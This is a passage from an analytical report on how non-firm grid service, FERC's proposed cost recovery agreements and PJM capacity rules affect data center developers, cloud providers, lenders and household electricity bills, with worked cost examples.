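The 120-hour threshold applies to a data center on a strong part of the network, which has no wait to avoid. It would gain only the $11 million capacity saving and perhaps a transmission discount. It might accept non-firm service at 60 hours of cuts, but the net saving would be small, and one bad year could erase several years of savings.

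In New England, where the operator could cut all 300 MW, 88 hours of full cuts would cost about $24 million a year, which is still small compared with $394 million.

### A cloud provider that promises uptime

A cloud provider rents computers to other companies and often promises that they will be available 99.9 percent of the time. That allows about 44 minutes of downtime a month. Contracts vary, but suppose the provider owes affected customers a credit of 10 percent of the month's bill if availability falls below 99.9 percent, and 30 percent if it falls below 99 percent.

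The 100 MW that PJM may cut supports about $73 million of computing a month. Just over seven hours of cuts in a month would bring availability below 99 percent, and the provider would owe about $22 million in credits, more than the battery costs for a year. If the 60 hours of cuts were spread evenly over three summer months, the credits would total $66 million, twelve times the $5.5 million of margin lost from the cuts themselves.

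The provider would still gain by opening early, because the last 100 MW brings in about $143 million a year, including the capacity saving, before any power cuts. But it would want a battery or engines from the first day, whereas a company training its own models could wait to see how often PJM cuts its power.

The provider could also discount the computing that runs on the 100 MW for customers who accept interruptions. That computing brings in $876 million a year, so a 2.3 percent discount would cost as much as the battery. Discounts are therefore an expensive way to cover brief cuts in power, unless the provider already has customers who pay less for work that can wait.

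### Power purchases, tariffs, leases and loans

A data center that wants a new power plant usually signs a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy the plant's output for perhaps 10 to 20 years. The developer borrows against the promised payments. A developer might need such a contract because capacity revenue alone may not cover the plant's costs. A 357 MW gas turbine, enough to match the site's capacity requirement, would cost about $536 million at $1,500 per kW. Financing and depreciation, at an assumed 12 percent a year, would come to $64 million a year before fuel and maintenance. The plant's 282 MW of accredited capacity would earn $33 million at the July auction price, or $18 million if the price fell to the floor of about $175 that Troutman Energy Report describes.

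Profits from selling energy would cover part of the gap. At the July price, the data center could cover the rest for at most $12 per MWh it uses, but it would be making a long commitment. If demand for its computing collapsed in year five, it would still owe the remaining payments unless it could resell the power. The contract also gives the data center no right to use the transmission lines, so PJM could still cut power to any part of the site on non-firm service.

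In states where utilities own power plants, a large-load tariff can have a similar effect. The utility builds the plant and the lines, and the data center agrees to pay a minimum bill for several years. Kansas has such a plan, which requires large loads to make minimum payments toward transmission. A minimum bill tied to contracted megawatts would not fall when the operator cuts the site's power, so the data center's owner could pay for service during hours when it gets none.

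Companies are already disputing these terms. Utility Dive reported in August that Microsoft and the developer PowerHouse Hillwood were contesting agreements for planned data centers in Wisconsin and Illinois. The filings in the Wisconsin dispute included a minimum transmission charge agreement.

A developer that leases its building to tenants has to decide who bears the power cuts. Landlords usually charge rent for the power capacity a tenant reserves and promise to keep it available. If the landlord takes non-firm service, the lease has to say how much notice tenants get, which equipment loses power first and whether the rent falls. At an assumed rent of $130 per kW per month, refunding the rent on 100 MW for 60 hours a year would cost the landlord about $1 million, while the tenants would lose $5.5 million of margin. The landlord therefore has too little reason to invest in batteries unless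 the tenants pay for them or the lease includes penalties.

Lenders tend to prefer firm power because a non-firm site's income depends on cuts that nobody can forecast well. PJM can also end non-firm service after repeated failures to comply. Suppose the building costs $3.6 billion and a bank would lend 70 percent of that on firm service. If the bank counts only the 200 MW of firm service, the loan shrinks by $840 million. If the owner's own funds cost five percentage points more a year than the loan, replacing that money adds $42 million a year, far more than the margin lost in 60 hours of cuts. A battery, engines, or a tenant with strong credit that agrees to pay rent during cuts could remove much of this cost.

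### The cost recovery agreements FERC proposed

Upgrade costs are included in transmission rates, so if a data center never opens, other customers pay for a line they may not need. The cost recovery agreement FERC proposed in June would move that risk to the data center's side.

PJM, the transmission owner and the data center's supplier would sign the agreement, so the supplier would need a separate contract with the data center to recover what it might owe under the agreement. FERC would also let transmission owners sign agreements directly with data centers, and it asked whether such an agreement could replace the supplier's if it protects other customers equally well.

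FERC's preliminary view is that the minimum payment should depend on the megawatts of service the supplier requests, but it is open to other methods, such as ones that allow for a site that grows in stages. The supplier would have to post enough security to cover what it owes. Security that the data center has already posted under a retail agreement could count. *Commissioner See's Remarks* (See, 2026) describes counting it as a way to avoid needless duplication. FERC did not set the size of the payment or the security. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) lists both among the questions on which FERC wanted more argument.

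A contract for a data center in Coal City, Illinois, shows how such terms can work. FERC's *Order Accepting Transmission Security Agreement* (2026) approved it in February. The utility Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) signed it directly with the developer, Aligned Data Centers. Each year ComEd works out a minimum contribution:

Minimum contribution = 80% × transmission charges on 80% of the scheduled load

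The minimum annual payment is 64 percent of what the full scheduled load would pay. If Aligned and its supplier pay less, Aligned owes the difference, up to a cap. It also owes a fee if it ends the contract early or permanently gives up part of its planned capacity. A bank letter of credit guarantees these payments for the whole term. If the bank declines to renew it, ComEd can draw the full remaining amount and hold it as cash. Aligned does not have to top up the letter of credit after ComEd draws on it.

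At an assumed transmission rate of $50,000 per MW-year, the 300 MW site would pay $15 million a year at full load, and its minimum payment under the same formula would be $9.6 million. If the site used only 150 MW, it would pay $7.5 million in ordinary charges and another $2.1 million to reach the minimum. FERC expects transmission owners to credit payments like these against the costs they recover from other customers.

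A minimum based on megawatts can still be too low to cover the upgrade's cost. If the site needs a $150 million upgrade that costs 12 percent a year to own and maintain, customers have to cover $18 million a year. A data center that never opened would pay $9.6 million under the ComEd formula, leaving other customers to pay $8.4 million. Even at full load, its charges would be $3 million short. FERC wants the minimum to be "commensurate with the costs incurred", so it would probably have to set a higher percentage where upgrades are expensive.

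Another gap is that upgrade costs may enter rates before a large load reaches its expected demand, according to Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2026), a coalition that promotes transmission. Minimum payments that start only when the data center opens would not help before then. The coalition lists upfront funding and exit charges among the remedies.

### Whether a site can be paid for a cut it already owes

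Demand response is a service that customers sell to the grid operator. In PJM, customers can promise to reduce their demand in an emergency, and PJM pays them in advance, according to the American Public Power Association. Customers can also earn money by cutting demand when energy prices are high. A data center on non-firm service is not paid for cuts. It accepts them as a term of service in return for an earlier connection and lower charges.

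Selling demand response and taking non-firm service are worth about the same amount of money to a data center. If PJM credited a full 100 MW of demand response at the July price, the data center would earn 100 × $325 × 365, or about $12 million a year. Non-firm service saves it $11 million in capacity costs. But PJM cuts non-firm service before it calls on paid demand response, so a site with non-firm service faces more cuts. A site that can get firm service without a long wait would therefore usually do better to take it and sell demand response.

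Selling the same 100 MW both ways would bring in about $23 million, but the region would get nothing extra for the second payment, because PJM has already left that 100 MW out of what it needs to supply in a shortage. The site could reasonably offer to cut part of its 200 MW of firm service as well. A 50 MW offer would earn up to $6 million, because PJM had bought capacity to serve that demand.

A May 2026 order from FERC describes two rules that would make double payment difficult. PJM caps the capacity a site can sell at the site's own contribution to the region's peak, which is the basis for its capacity charges. Before large utilities' customers can register to sell energy reductions, PJM also asks the utility or supplier whether the customer already owes the reduction under another contract. If nobody answers within ten business days, PJM assumes there is no conflict and accepts the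 registration, which weakens the second safeguard.

In May, FERC approved a change that lets customers with net metering, who get bill credit for power they send to the grid, earn money for regulation (the fine balancing of supply and demand) while sending out power. It did not rule on the broader question of payment for cuts that a customer already owes. PJM told FERC that it knew of no net metering program in its region that allows systems above 5 MW, so the net metering change offers little to a 300 MW site. The market monitor objected that PJM had set no size limit of its own.

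PJM's rules therefore probably rule out payment for the non-firm 100 MW, but FERC has not yet applied them to the new services. A clear ban in the tariff would settle the matter. In April, PJM also proposed new penalties and bonuses for paid demand response, according to a June letter from FERC (2026).

### What households pay

FERC's (2026) fact sheet on why its June orders matter lists "Protects Ratepayers" first. The orders could reduce some transmission costs for households, but they do much less about the price of generating capacity.

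Including existing and expected data centers in the demand forecast added about $6.5 billion, or 65 percent, to the cost of PJM's December 2025 auction. That is about $7.60 per MWh if spread evenly over the electricity PJM expects its region to use in 2026. At that rate, a household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay roughly $76 more a year. Actual bills depend on how each state and utility divides capacity costs.

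A data center adds less to this bill if part of its service is non-firm, but the 300 MW site would still add 200 MW of firm demand. The auction price is already at its cap, so that demand cannot raise the price further, but it worsens the shortage, and households share the risk of outages. A new plant paid for by the data center would help with both problems.

Projects that never open can also raise prices by inflating PJM's forecast. *Commissioner Rosner's Remarks* (Rosner, 2026) blamed speculative projects for "unnecessarily high prices for consumers" and urged operators to check whether developers control their sites. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reported that the Department of Energy asked in October for continuous tracking of delayed, reduced and canceled projects, so that the customers responsible for new generation pay for it. FERC's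 proposed cost recovery agreements cover only transmission.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's residential customers, says the agreements do too little even there. In a complaint filed in May, it argues that PJM's method of dividing transmission costs makes existing customers subsidize large loads. PJM spreads half the cost of its largest regional lines across all its zones by peak demand and assigns the other half by modeled use. If data centers in Virginia need a $1 billion line, a zone elsewhere with 5 percent of the region's peak pays at least $25 million. A Virginia data center's payment to its local transmission owner under such an agreement may do nothing to reduce that share.

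FERC wrote in June that it did not mean to change how regions divide upgrade costs. But *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework* (Bielak 2026), a presentation by PJM's director of interconnection planning, lists among the order's requirements that new large loads pay for the transmission they need for firm service. FERC's proposed minimum payment would not guarantee that they do.

Concentric Energy Advisors (2026), a consultancy, found that other customers pay significantly more if data centers and other large loads pay directly for their own upgrades and are then excused from ordinary network charges. A site that paid $60 million for an upgrade and avoided an assumed $15 million a year in charges would come out ahead after four years.

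The industry argues that large loads can lower everyone's bills by sharing the network's fixed costs. Camus Energy, which sells grid software, made this case for flexible loads in comments that PJM (2026) collected. The argument holds when the new customer needs little construction. The 300 MW site's 200 MW of firm service would require no upgrade and would bring in $10 million a year at the assumed rate, reducing what other customers owe by the same amount.

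New load doesn't cover its costs where upgrades are expensive. Buckeye puts the cost of upgrades for 10 GW of growth in the Dominion zone at $12 billion, or $1.2 million per MW. At 12 percent a year, that adds $144,000 in annual costs per megawatt, nearly three times the $50,000 the new load would pay. Buckeye's estimate may include work that the region would have needed anyway, but the new load would cover its costs only if the estimate were almost three times too high.

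State regulators then decide how much of a utility's transmission and capacity costs households pay. The Joint Consumer Advocates, a group of consumer advocates from Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois, told FERC in comments that treating new large loads differently from other customers is necessary to keep residential rates reasonable. A state can do this by putting data centers in their own rate class. Without a separate class, a utility may charge households part of the cost of a line it built for a data center, even when the data center pays its minimum in full.
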